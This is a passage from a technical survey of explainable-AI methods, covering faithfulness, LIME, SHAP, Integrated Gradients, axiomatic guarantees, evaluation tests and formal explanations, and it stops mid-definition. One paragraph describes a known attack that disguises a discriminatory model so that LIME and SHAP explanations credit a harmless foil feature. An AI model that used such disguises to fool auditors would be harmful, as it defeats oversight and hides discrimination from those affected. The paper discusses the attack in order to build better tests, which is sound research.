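# Explanation methods with mathematical guarantees, and why faithfulness matters for judging whether a model performs

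## What it means for a model to perform and for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation of a machine-learning model states why the model gives its outputs. It may list the input features that counted most towards one prediction, or describe the algorithm that a neural network runs internally. Doctors, lenders, regulators and developers want explanations partly to judge the model. A diagnostic program will probably keep working in a new clinic if it responds to signs of disease, but it may not if it responds to something else. The law sometimes requires reasons too. Creditors in the United States must state the principal reasons when they refuse a loan, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that when a model makes the decision, those reasons have to reflect the model's actual basis for it.

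An explanation is evidence about a model only to the extent that it is true of that model. Most explanation methods have no proof that their explanations meet this condition. A smaller group of methods has theorems, but researchers disagree about whether the theorems are necessary, whether they prove the right thing, and whether anyone needs explanations when they can test the model directly.

### When a model performs

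A performing model is one that meets a stated standard on its task over the inputs it will face in use. Write *f* for the model, *Q* for the distribution of inputs *x* and correct answers *y* that it will meet in use, and τ for the accuracy that its users require. If accuracy is the standard, the model performs when

Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ f(x) = y ] ≥ τ.

A test score estimates the same probability for *P*, the distribution that supplied the test sample. A score of 95% on 1,000 test cases has a sampling error of only about 1.4 percentage points either way. But the estimate carries over to *Q* only if *P* and *Q* are alike in whatever the model depends on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a contract about the model's average performance on future data from *P*, which doesn't cover data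 from other distributions.

In an invented example, two programs, a lung model and a watermark model, sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Hospital A tests both on 1,000 films, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and each gets 950 right. The lung model's output depends on cloudy patches in the lungs, while the watermark model's depends on a small mark that the scanner in one ward stamps in the corner of its films. Most of the hospital's pneumonia patients are in that ward, so the mark appears on 475 of the 500 pneumonia films and 25 of the other 500, and the rule "mark present, therefore pneumonia" is right 950 times. Hospital B's scanners stamp no mark, so the watermark model returns "no pneumonia" for every patient there. Half of them have pneumonia, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The lung model still scores 95%. If the standard is 90% accuracy at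 both hospitals, only the lung model performs, although the two models' scores at hospital A are identical.

The mark is a spurious feature, meaning that it matches the right answer in this data but not in general. Breaking the score down by type of error may not expose it, because the lung model may also miss 25 cases and raise 25 false alarms. Testing both models on the fifty films where the mark and the disease do not match would expose it. The watermark model gets all fifty wrong, while the lung model gets 47 or 48 right if its mistakes have nothing to do with the mark. But someone has to suspect the mark before they can count those films. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-world Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a real comparison of this kind by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who examined a network that detects collapsed lungs. They measured its area under the curve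 (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with 0.5 as chance. The network's AUC was 0.940 on films that showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and 0.770 on films without one.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe a real case close to the invented one. They gathered 158,323 chest films from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on films from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on a joint test set of new films from those two places, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Ranking the films in the joint test set by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, without using the images, gave an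 AUC of 0.861. Separate networks could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. The pneumonia network could therefore have relied on differences between hospitals, but these results don't show whether it did. To investigate further, the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rates differed tenfold, the internal score was higher than with a balanced set, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

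A second hospital is therefore a better test than the first, but it doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the COVID-19 classifiers of the early pandemic and found that the models lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. When they swapped the letters that mark left and right between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film, the predicted odds of COVID shifted with the letters, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Other shortcuts, such as the patient's position in front of the detector, held in both datasets, so part of the remaining performance may have been spurious too. If hospital B also stamped the films from its pneumonia ward, the watermark model would pass there as well.

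Bad data can produce such a model, but so can an underspecified training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. A procedure that selects by that score alone can't distinguish the lung model from the watermark model, so it returns one or the other more or less by accident. The team trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. In medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of illness from health records, models with matching test scores performed differently on stress tests, which measure behaviour on specially chosen inputs.

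Whether a model performs also depends on which standard its users state. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH films and tested them on films from Stanford and Hanoi. The networks still ranked patients fairly well, but the cut-off points above which they report a finding did not hold up. At Stanford, one network's detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% of cases to 0.8%, although its AUC for the same finding, which measures ranking, stayed above 0.82. That network performs at Stanford if the standard is how well it ranks patients, but fails if the standard is how many cases it catches.

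### Explanations, faithful and plausible

An explanation can lead us to suspect that a model relies on a mark in the image. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a COVID-19 classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. An explanation method traced the similarity between the positive X-rays to text annotations they shared, a link that no score would have revealed.

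Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) represents it as a list of *K* numbers for an input with *K* features. For an image, the scores make a heat map, or saliency map. Many methods compute the scores relative to a baseline, a reference input such as a uniform grey picture. Other methods return a set of features without scores. Such a set is a sufficient explanation if fixing those features provably keeps the output the same, however the other features vary within a stated range. For the watermark model, the corner pixels are a sufficient explanation, because no change in the lungs can alter its answer. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In the watermark model, it might be a few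 units that detect the mark and pass a signal to the output.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. It can be either, both or neither. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that other language processing researchers kept conflating the two, and asked them to evaluate each separately. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration score heat maps separately on plausibility and fidelity. For example, a heat map for pneumonia is plausible if it highlights the areas where a radiologist would look for the disease, and it has fidelity if it agrees with the mechanism behind the model's output.

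Suppose a reviewer at hospital A receives a heat map for the watermark model that highlights the lungs. This could easily happen, because some explanation methods give the same picture even after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, citing earlier experiments. The picture may therefore depend more on the X-ray than on the model. The reviewer sees what a radiologist would look at, concludes that the model responds to disease, and approves it for hospital B. A faithful map would have highlighted only the corner of the X-ray, which would have looked absurd and led the reviewer to reject the model. The unfaithful map does more harm because it is more convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with an explanation of it, and suggest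 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An unfaithful map can also lead to the opposite mistake, if it happens to highlight the corner for the lung model and the reviewer rejects a good model.

Jacovi and Goldberg keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, because people who could see by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the more general point that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) offers a practical version, in which a claim is directly verifiable if one can run a query on the model whose result settles whether the claim is true. For example, "Without the mark, this film would get a different answer" is directly verifiable, because one can paint over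 the mark and run the model again.

Jacovi and Goldberg themselves raise a reasonable objection to this argument. They describe a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its explanations are unfaithful by construction, but users who trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible will make better decisions than users without the system. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, provided that it looks more plausible when the output is right.

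Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible explanations accompany correct outputs. They measured plausibility by how strongly a map concentrates on the chest, and asked how often a correct finding had a more chest-centred map than a false alarm. For their convolutional network, this happened 48.4% of the time at the training hospital, no better than chance, and 61.8% of the time in Hanoi. The network's confidence separated correct findings from false alarms better in both places, at 64.6% and 68.5%. Much of the apparent signal in Hanoi came from the mix of diseases, since the typical figure within single diseases was 53%. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure of what a radiologist finds convincing, and the study concerns single outputs, whereas a reviewer judges a whole model. Still, the results show that a correlation between plausibility and correctness can't be assumed.

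Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it will be unfaithful in some cases. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, and they want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. The degree also depends on how the model is tested. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions (such as masking a word) and a tolerance for error. Researchers have proposed many formal measures of this kind, and Shanklin and colleagues show that some of them rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

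Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on exactly what it claims, as a real case similar to the watermark model shows. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched an image network for attention heads, the components that weight some parts of an input over others, with unusually narrow focus. One head out of 144 concentrated on the text in the corner in 123 of 200 chest films. When the researchers digitally replaced the text with surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected films and stayed about the same in the rest. They then switched the head off in a chest X-ray classifier. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected films and 5.2% of the others, so the text made no visible difference. Removing two more suspect heads did not change this result.

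Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the network stores the corner text in additional places, but their results are equally consistent with the classifier's answers never having depended on the text. Filling in the text showed that it drives the head, but nothing in the study showed that the head drives the diagnosis. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into evidence drawn from the model and the meaning that people give to it. The attention weights are sound evidence that this head responds to corner text, but the claim that the model diagnoses from corner text is an interpretation that these data don't support.

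### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee is a theorem about what an explanation or a bound gets right, with a claim, a set of assumptions, and a range of inputs for which the claim holds. For the watermark model, the claim might be that the model still returns "pneumonia" when the corner pixels of one film stay fixed and the other pixels change. One assumption is that the arithmetic in the proof matches the arithmetic on the hospital's computer. The range might include every possible brightness for the other pixels, or only small changes from the original film. A proof for small changes is much weaker because it doesn't show what the model would return for a different pair of lungs.

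Such a theorem concerns one output of one model. It does not establish whether a corner mark is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia, which is a question for a doctor. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) treats guarantees about outputs and guarantees about explanations as separate, because a proof that a prediction is reliable does not show whether the heat map beside it reflects the model's computation.

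Other theorems address performance itself. An accuracy bound is a number that the model's true accuracy provably does not fall below. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy with its proof. If the explanation is poor, the bound is still true but low, and a bound near zero is vacuous, meaning true but useless. The range of inputs matters as much for these bounds as it does for explanations. A proof that the watermark model is at least 94% accurate on films like those of hospital A would be correct, but it would not guarantee any level of accuracy on films from hospital B.

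A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, but a sound method may fail to certify some things that are true. For example, suppose a network takes a quantity *x* between 0 and 1 and computes *x* − *x*, which is always 0. One fast way to bound a network's output is to track only the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. This procedure records the range 0 to 1 for each *x*, does not account for their being the same number, and concludes that the difference lies between −1 and 1. That conclusion is true, but it is too loose to certify that the output stays below 0.5. Tracking how the quantities are related would make that certificate possible, but it takes more computing time, and in a network with millions of such steps the imprecision accumulates.

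A sound method therefore needs a way to abstain. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) builds one into the model. A classifier named Arthur receives a piece of the input without being told which of two programs selected it. Merlin selects pieces that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects pieces meant to mislead it. Arthur can output a class or "Don't know!". Soundness here is the probability that Arthur, given a piece from Morgana, either outputs the right class or abstains. Completeness is the probability that it outputs the right class when given a piece from Merlin. Completeness is needed because a classifier that always abstained would have perfect soundness.

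### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

A procedure for judging whether a model performs may combine a score, an explanation and a proof, but it ends in a pass or a fail. Its two error rates are the share of non-performing models that it passes and the share of performing models that it fails.

If 80 of 100 candidate models perform, a procedure that passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones passes 72 good models and 2 bad ones, so 97% of the models that pass are good. A procedure based on heat maps that highlight the lungs whatever the model does might pass 90% of both kinds, which is 72 good models and 18 bad ones. Then 80% of the models that pass are good, the same share as among the candidates, so the reviewers have learned nothing, though they may well feel better informed. A third procedure requires a proof that accuracy in use meets the standard. If the method is sound and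 its assumptions hold, it passes no bad models, but it may find proofs for only 24 of the 80 good ones and fail to pass the other 56.

How bad each error is depends on the use. For a hospital choosing a screening program, wrongly rejecting a good one means losing a tool, while wrongly accepting a bad one means sending sick people home. Researchers disagree mainly about what it takes to keep both error rates tolerable, and they hold four views. Some think approximate explanations are good enough once tested, so a heat map needs no proof if experiments show that the method used to draw it tracks what models compute. Others think explanations must be verified by logic, because experiments sample a few inputs and only a proof can cover every input in a range. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) takes a third view, that an explanation should yield a proof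 of performance, with the tightness of the resulting accuracy bound as a measure of how faithful the explanation was. Those who hold the fourth view think direct testing makes explanations unnecessary, because people only want to know how the model behaves and can find out by running it on enough well-chosen inputs.

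## The view that approximate explanations are good enough once tested

People who defend approximate explanations accept that they are incomplete. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that a completely faithful explanation would often have to describe the whole model. They ask only for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behavior near the input in question. Their method, LIME, uses only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. On a laptop, it took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes to explain one by a large image network.

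On this view, an explanation gives developers something to check on the model. The check may reveal a fault that does not show up in the test score, and if the explanation turns out to be wrong, they have only lost some time.

### Faults that attribution has exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which correctly classified 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheism posts. Deleting the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

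The best-known case involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures, and both had excellent test scores. The team drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had missed these tags for many years.

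To test this, the team cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar maps. It sorted the older classifier's horse maps into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. The program also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when checking maps for all twenty classes by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that the software added to make pictures square. Filling the borders differently strongly affected the network's output.

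*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function. LRP found both image faults despite this defect, which supports the view that an imperfect method can be useful if someone checks what it finds. But we can't tell from published successes how often the methods miss a fault. Researchers can measure that only by planting faults themselves.

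### How four methods produce their scores

Consider an invented lending program that rates an applicant's income, *x*₁, and savings, *x*₂, and returns the smaller rating:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂).

An applicant has an income rating of 1 and a savings rating of 3, so the output is 1. How much of the output is due to each feature?

The **gradient** lists the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each the rate at which the output changes when feature xᵢ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Near (1, 3) the output equals the income rating, so the gradient is (1, 0). The gradient takes little computation, but it describes the function only near the point where it is computed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, even though only *x* could have raised the output.

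**LIME** fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the input. It switches random sets of features off by giving them a replacement value (a grey patch, for example, in an image), runs the model on each altered input *z*, and looks for the linear formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here *z*′ records which features are on (1) or off (0), *D* is a distance measure, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as altered inputs get further from the original. The user also limits how many features *g* may include. The coefficients of *g* are the scores.

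Suppose "off" means a rating of 0. The lending program returns 1 when both features are on and 0 in the other three cases. If all four cases have equal weight, the best formula is −¼ + ½z′₁ + ½z′₂, so each feature scores ½. The formula gives ¾ for the actual applicant, but the program returns 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating such errors and showing them to the user with the explanation.

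**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα.

With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, 3α). Income is the smaller rating along the whole line, so the partial derivatives are 1 for income and 0 for savings. Income therefore scores (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 and savings scores (3 − 0) × 0 = 0. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

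**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, uses the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what he or she adds, over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. For *M* features,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

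where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. With the single baseline (0, 0), *v*(*S*) is just the output when the features outside *S* are 0. If income comes first, it adds f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and savings then adds f(1, 3) − f(1, 0) = 1. If savings comes first, it adds 0 and income adds 1. Each feature averages ½.

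Calculating SHAP scores exactly involves 2ᴹ sets of features, so in practice programs estimate them. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces SHAP scores if it uses different weights π, which are infinite when every feature is on or every feature is off. The infinite weights force the formula to be exact in both cases. In the lending example, the formula becomes 0 + ½z′₁ + ½z′₂, which gives the correct output of 1 for the applicant. Most estimates also treat the features as independent, although income and savings are not.

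The baseline can matter as much as the method. Suppose the lender uses an average savings rating of 2 as the baseline instead of 0, and keeps 0 for income. Replacing the applicant's savings rating with the baseline then changes nothing, because 2 is still higher than the applicant's income rating, so all the credit goes to income.

| Method | Income and savings scores, baseline (0, 0) | Income and savings scores, baseline (0, 2) |
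|---|---|---|
| Gradient (uses no baseline) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| SHAP | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues used this function, input and baseline (0, 0) to compare their method with the Shapley value. They say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

### What the axioms guarantee

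Integrated Gradients and SHAP come with theorems, and users often consider them more reliable for that reason. The two axioms that matter most are completeness and linearity. Write *A*ⱼ(f, μ, x) for the score of feature *j*, where μ is the baseline distribution (a single point, in the lending example). Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define a method as complete if, for every model, baseline and input,

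Σⱼ Aⱼ(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

Under the axiom, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. In the lending example that difference is 1, so scores of 1 and 0 satisfy the axiom, as do scores of ½ and ½.

Linearity has two definitions. For Sundararajan and colleagues it means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, *a*f₁ + *b*f₂, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Bilodeau and colleagues define it for models in which features do not interact. If f(x) = Σⱼ f⁽ʲ⁾(xⱼ), then

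Aⱼ(f, μ, x) = A(f⁽ʲ⁾, μⱼ, xⱼ),

where μⱼ is the baseline distribution of feature *j* alone. Each feature gets the score it would get if its own part of the model were the whole model.

For a model without interactions, the axioms together determine every score. Applying completeness to the one-feature model f⁽ʲ⁾ gives feature *j* a score of f⁽ʲ⁾(xⱼ) minus the average of f⁽ʲ⁾ on the baseline, which is exactly what the feature contributes. If the lender added the two ratings instead of taking the smaller one, every complete and linear method would give income a score of 1 and savings a score of 3 relative to the baseline (0, 0). When features interact, completeness still fixes the total, but the total can be divided among them in many ways.

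Further axioms can narrow the choice to one method. Lundberg and Lee argue from older results in game theory that only SHAP's scores have three properties: they add up to the output, they are zero for missing features, and they never fall when a feature's contribution to the model grows. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates these properties more carefully and objects that Lundberg and Lee left some terms undefined and did not prove a uniqueness claim. Another theorem shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method that always treats interchangeable features alike, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results hold only within a type of method fixed in advance. Two methods can therefore each be the only one to satisfy a reasonable list of axioms and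 still give different explanations for the same applicant.

None of these theorems guarantees that a statement about the model's behaviour is true. Integrated Gradients gives savings a score of 0, so a reader may conclude that savings do not affect the decision, but the output would fall from 1 to 0 if the applicant's savings rating fell to 0. SHAP gives savings a score of ½, so a reader may advise the applicant to save more, which would not change the output. Both inferences are wrong even though the scores satisfy the axioms.

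Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau's team proves that, for rich classes of models, such inferences can be no better than random guessing.

The plain gradient does come with a theorem about model behaviour, which Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) prove in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*. If a differentiable classifier has a positive gradient for a continuous feature, a small enough increase in the feature raises the predicted probability and a small enough decrease lowers it. The theorem does not specify how small the change must be, which depends on the input.

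They also compared methods on logistic regression, a simple model whose weights show directly how strongly each feature pushes the prediction. On three datasets, the rank correlation between the scores and the weights was 1.000 for the gradient and between 0.976 and 1.000 for LIME, but only between −0.073 and 0.272 for SHAP. SHAP's low correlations are not evidence of a calculation error. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a large weight scores zero when its value is average. The comparison tested how well the scores matched the model's sensitivity to each feature, which the gradient measures and SHAP does not. A user who read the SHAP scores as sensitivities on these datasets would therefore rank the features very differently from the weights.

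### Testing explanations with real data: AXE

If the axioms can't show that an explanation is right, defenders of this view must rely on tests. A common test alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. This creates artificial inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, repeated an attack by Slack and colleagues that disguises a discriminatory model. The disguised model's output depends on race or gender for realistic inputs, but on a harmless feature, called a foil, for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanation therefore attributes the output to the foil.

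Their own test, AXE, uses only real cases. For each case, it finds the *k* cases most similar on the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest, and uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict the model's output for this one. The AXE score is the share of correct predictions, since a good explanation should name the features that best predict the model's output.

The team built ten disguised models from three datasets on credit, reoffending and crime rates. For each model, they wrote correct explanations, which named the protected feature, and incorrect ones, which named a foil. AXE scored the correct explanations higher for all ten models, at 0.955 to 1.000 against 0.680 to 0.765 for the foils. A test that alters the most important feature failed on three models, and one that alters the unimportant features failed on seven.

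AXE measures which features predict the output, and these need not be the features the model uses. Suppose someone records each of the 1,000 films at hospital A as two yes-or-no entries, one for the watermark and one for the cloudy patches that the lung model detects. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the entries match on about 905 films. An explanation of the watermark model that names the mark would score 1.00, and one that names the patches would score about 0.905. AXE would rank them correctly, but only because of the roughly 95 films where the entries differ. If the mark and the patches always appeared together, both explanations would score 1.00. Painting over the mark would distinguish them, but would again require an artificial input. The disguised models were also an easy case in one respect, since each relied on a single protected feature.

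Rawal and colleagues want to use AXE to choose among models in a Rashomon set, which are models that make similar predictions but may arrive at them differently. A lender with several equally accurate models could then pick one that does not depend on race. For this to work, the test must respond to differences between the models. Six other measures compare an explanation with a fixed correct answer, such as the weights of a linear model. Rawal and colleagues show that these measures consider only the order and signs of the weights, so they give an explanation the same score whether the two weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3. AXE uses the model's own outputs, so its score can change from one model to the next. But the experiment with disguised models tested explanations of one model at a time and did not test whether people who use AXE choose better models.

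### Training an explainer to pass the tests: DeepFaith

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce explanations that score well on ten measures of faithfulness at once. All ten measure how the output changes when features are removed. Four test whether the total score of the removed features correlates with the change in output, and the other six test only whether the features are in the right order of importance.

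For one task, the team ran 14 existing methods on 20,000 images. They discarded near-duplicates and any explanation that fell below a cut-off on any of the ten measures. The new network first learned to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then gradually shifted towards a direct goal, which was a high correlation between the summed scores of removed features and the change in output. Both stages were necessary. On retinal scans, one of the ten measures reached 0.897 with both stages, 0.655 with imitation alone and 0.240 with the direct goal alone.

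Guo and colleagues compared DeepFaith with existing methods on 12 tasks that covered images, text and tables, ranking the methods on each measure and averaging the ranks. DeepFaith's average rank ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 across the tasks. It had the best average on ten tasks and tied for best on the other two, which both involved sorting news stories. Once trained, DeepFaith explained one picture in 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients and 121 for LIME.

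These results show that a network can learn to score well on the ten measures, but not that its explanations are true. The team used the measures to select the training examples, and one measure is nearly identical to the direct training goal, so DeepFaith had an advantage over methods that weren't tuned to the measures. DeepFaith also doesn't query the model when it produces an explanation. If a hospital retrained its diagnostic model, the explainer would continue to describe the old model until someone retrained the explainer too.

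The paper includes a theorem that one set of scores can be the best possible on all ten measures if a single set achieves the highest possible correlation for every collection of feature removals. The lending program does not meet this condition. With a baseline of (0, 0), removing income, savings or both lowers the output by 1. When the collection consists of removing nothing, income alone, and both, the correlation is perfect only if savings scores 0. When savings alone replaces income alone, income must score 0 instead. Both scores can't be 0, because the correlation would then be undefined. The theorem is valid, but it doesn't cover this program or the trained network, which only approximates the ideal scores.

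### When several methods agree

Popular explanation methods often disagree. Rawal and colleagues show four explanations of the same prediction that a patient has diabetes. The gradient method ranked a family history score first, while SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all gave blood glucose high importance. Body mass index was evidence against diabetes according to SHAP, but evidence for it according to LIME and Integrated Gradients.

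One response is to trust only what several methods agree on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, base this idea on scientists' practice of confirming results by independent methods. Methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error, so agreement makes it less likely that an explanation is an artefact of one method. Their criterion requires that two methods with the same goal give explanations of the same prediction that differ by less than a set tolerance. They add that explanations of clearly different cases should usually differ, so that the methods do not agree blindly.

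But Schuster and Boge also argue that agreement is not enough, because all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. In the lending program, all four methods give income 1 and savings 0 with the baseline (0, 2), so a reviewer might conclude that savings do not matter. Yet an applicant with the same income rating and a savings rating of ½ would get half the output. The methods miss this because savings start to matter below a rating of 1, while the gradient covers only the area right around 3 and the other three methods cover only ratings from 2 to 3. The methods are also not fully independent, since LIME and SHAP can use the same regression with different weights. With the baseline (0, 0), the methods split two against two, so there is no majority to follow.

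Schuster and Boge therefore want each method to pass a test before anyone compares it with others. The method should give similar explanations for similar models or predictions, and different explanations for different ones, with some exceptions. Saliency maps that do not change with a network's weights fail this test. The four methods would fail it here too, if someone thought to compare the lending program with one that returns the income rating and ignores savings. With the baseline (0, 2), the methods give both programs the same scores, 1 and 0.

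Schuster and Boge's study is conceptual and reports no new experiments. The studies they cite show that failing such tests discredits an explanation. Those studies do not show how often an explanation that passes is correct. Researchers could measure that only on models where they already know the right explanation.

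## The view that explanations must be verified by logic

An explanation can pass every test and still be false for inputs that nobody tried. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) consider this unacceptable in high-risk settings. They want each explanation to be a precise statement about the model that a program has proved from the model's structure. They call this approach formal explainable AI (formal XAI).

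### Why high-risk uses might need proofs

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev begin with an invented example in which Bessie and Clive apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank's program rejects Clive, with the explanation that he is between 30 and 45 and has an income between 50,000 and 70,000. It approves Bessie with exactly the same explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite earlier experiments in which explanations from methods like LIME conflicted in this way up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models.

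Marques-Silva (2024), in *An Overview of Symbolic Explainability*, calls the correctness of explanations "paramount" in uses such as law enforcement, critical infrastructure and self-driving cars. The case for proof is strongest when the people who rely on an explanation can't test it. Defenders of approximate explanations rely on developers to catch the false ones, but Clive can't run the bank's program, and a court may act on an explanation it can't check.

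According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, the problem persists even when a model is simple enough to read. Anyone can list the conditions on the path that leads to a decision tree's prediction, but in experiments they cite, often more than 80% of the paths contained conditions that the prediction did not need.

Proofs require access to the model's internal structure, which LIME does not need. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think direct access is necessary anyway. Methods that estimate what normal inputs look like need the training data, which may be unavailable or no longer resemble the inputs the model receives.

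### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Write κ(x) for the class that the model assigns to an input *x*, *v* for the input that needs explaining, and *c* for its class, κ(v). A set *X* of features is a sufficient explanation if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call this an abductive explanation. "Every input" covers every combination of values the features can take, including combinations that have never occurred. The set of all features always meets the condition, so they also require *X* to be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. Bessie and Clive could not have shared a sufficient explanation, because it would have guaranteed both approval and refusal for each of them.

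The definition also gives a clear answer in the lending example, where the attribution scores did not. Suppose the lender approves an application when the smaller of the two ratings is at least 1. An applicant with 1 for income and 3 for savings is approved, but neither rating is sufficient alone, because the lender would refuse the application if the other were 0. The only sufficient explanation contains both features, although Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gave savings a score of 0.

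A contrastive explanation answers the question of what would have to change for the model to give a different output. It is a set *Y* of features for which

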